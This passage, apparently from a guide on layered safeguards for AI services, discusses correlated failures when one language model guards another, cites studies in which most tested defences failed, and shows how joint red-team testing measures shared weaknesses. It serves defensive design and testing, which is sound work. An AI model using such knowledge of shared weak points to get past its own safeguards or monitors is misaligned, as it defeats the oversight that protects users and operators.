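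The gain depends on how well the vetting keeps attackers out. If they can buy a vetted account for a few dollars, far more than 10% of determined attackers may get through. The operator should therefore include the price of an account when estimating the difficulty of bypass, and restore the least dangerous features first.

### When both layers have the same weakness

The main objection to combining safeguards is that several layers may fail for the same reason. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent. If both miss the same attacks, they would still miss 10% together, and the second filter would add only false positives.

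This is a serious problem when one language model guards another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Using different techniques doesn't guarantee independence either. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences that used a variety of approaches, and most failed. But they tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how well a combination would have worked.

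A restriction in ordinary software complements a filter better because no wording can make it open a closed network connection. The two can still fail together if both use the same wrong estimate of a user's age or if one stolen administrator account can turn both off. An operator can reduce these risks by giving the two safeguards separate controls and making the service refuse requests when either stops working.

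Testing the layers together can show whether they share a weakness. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, and each layer alone lets 100 through. If the failures are independent, about ten attempts should get past both. If 60 do, the second layer is stopping only 40% of what gets past the first, though it stops 90% of all attempts. The operator should use the measured joint failure rate in the comparison rather than the product of the two separate rates.
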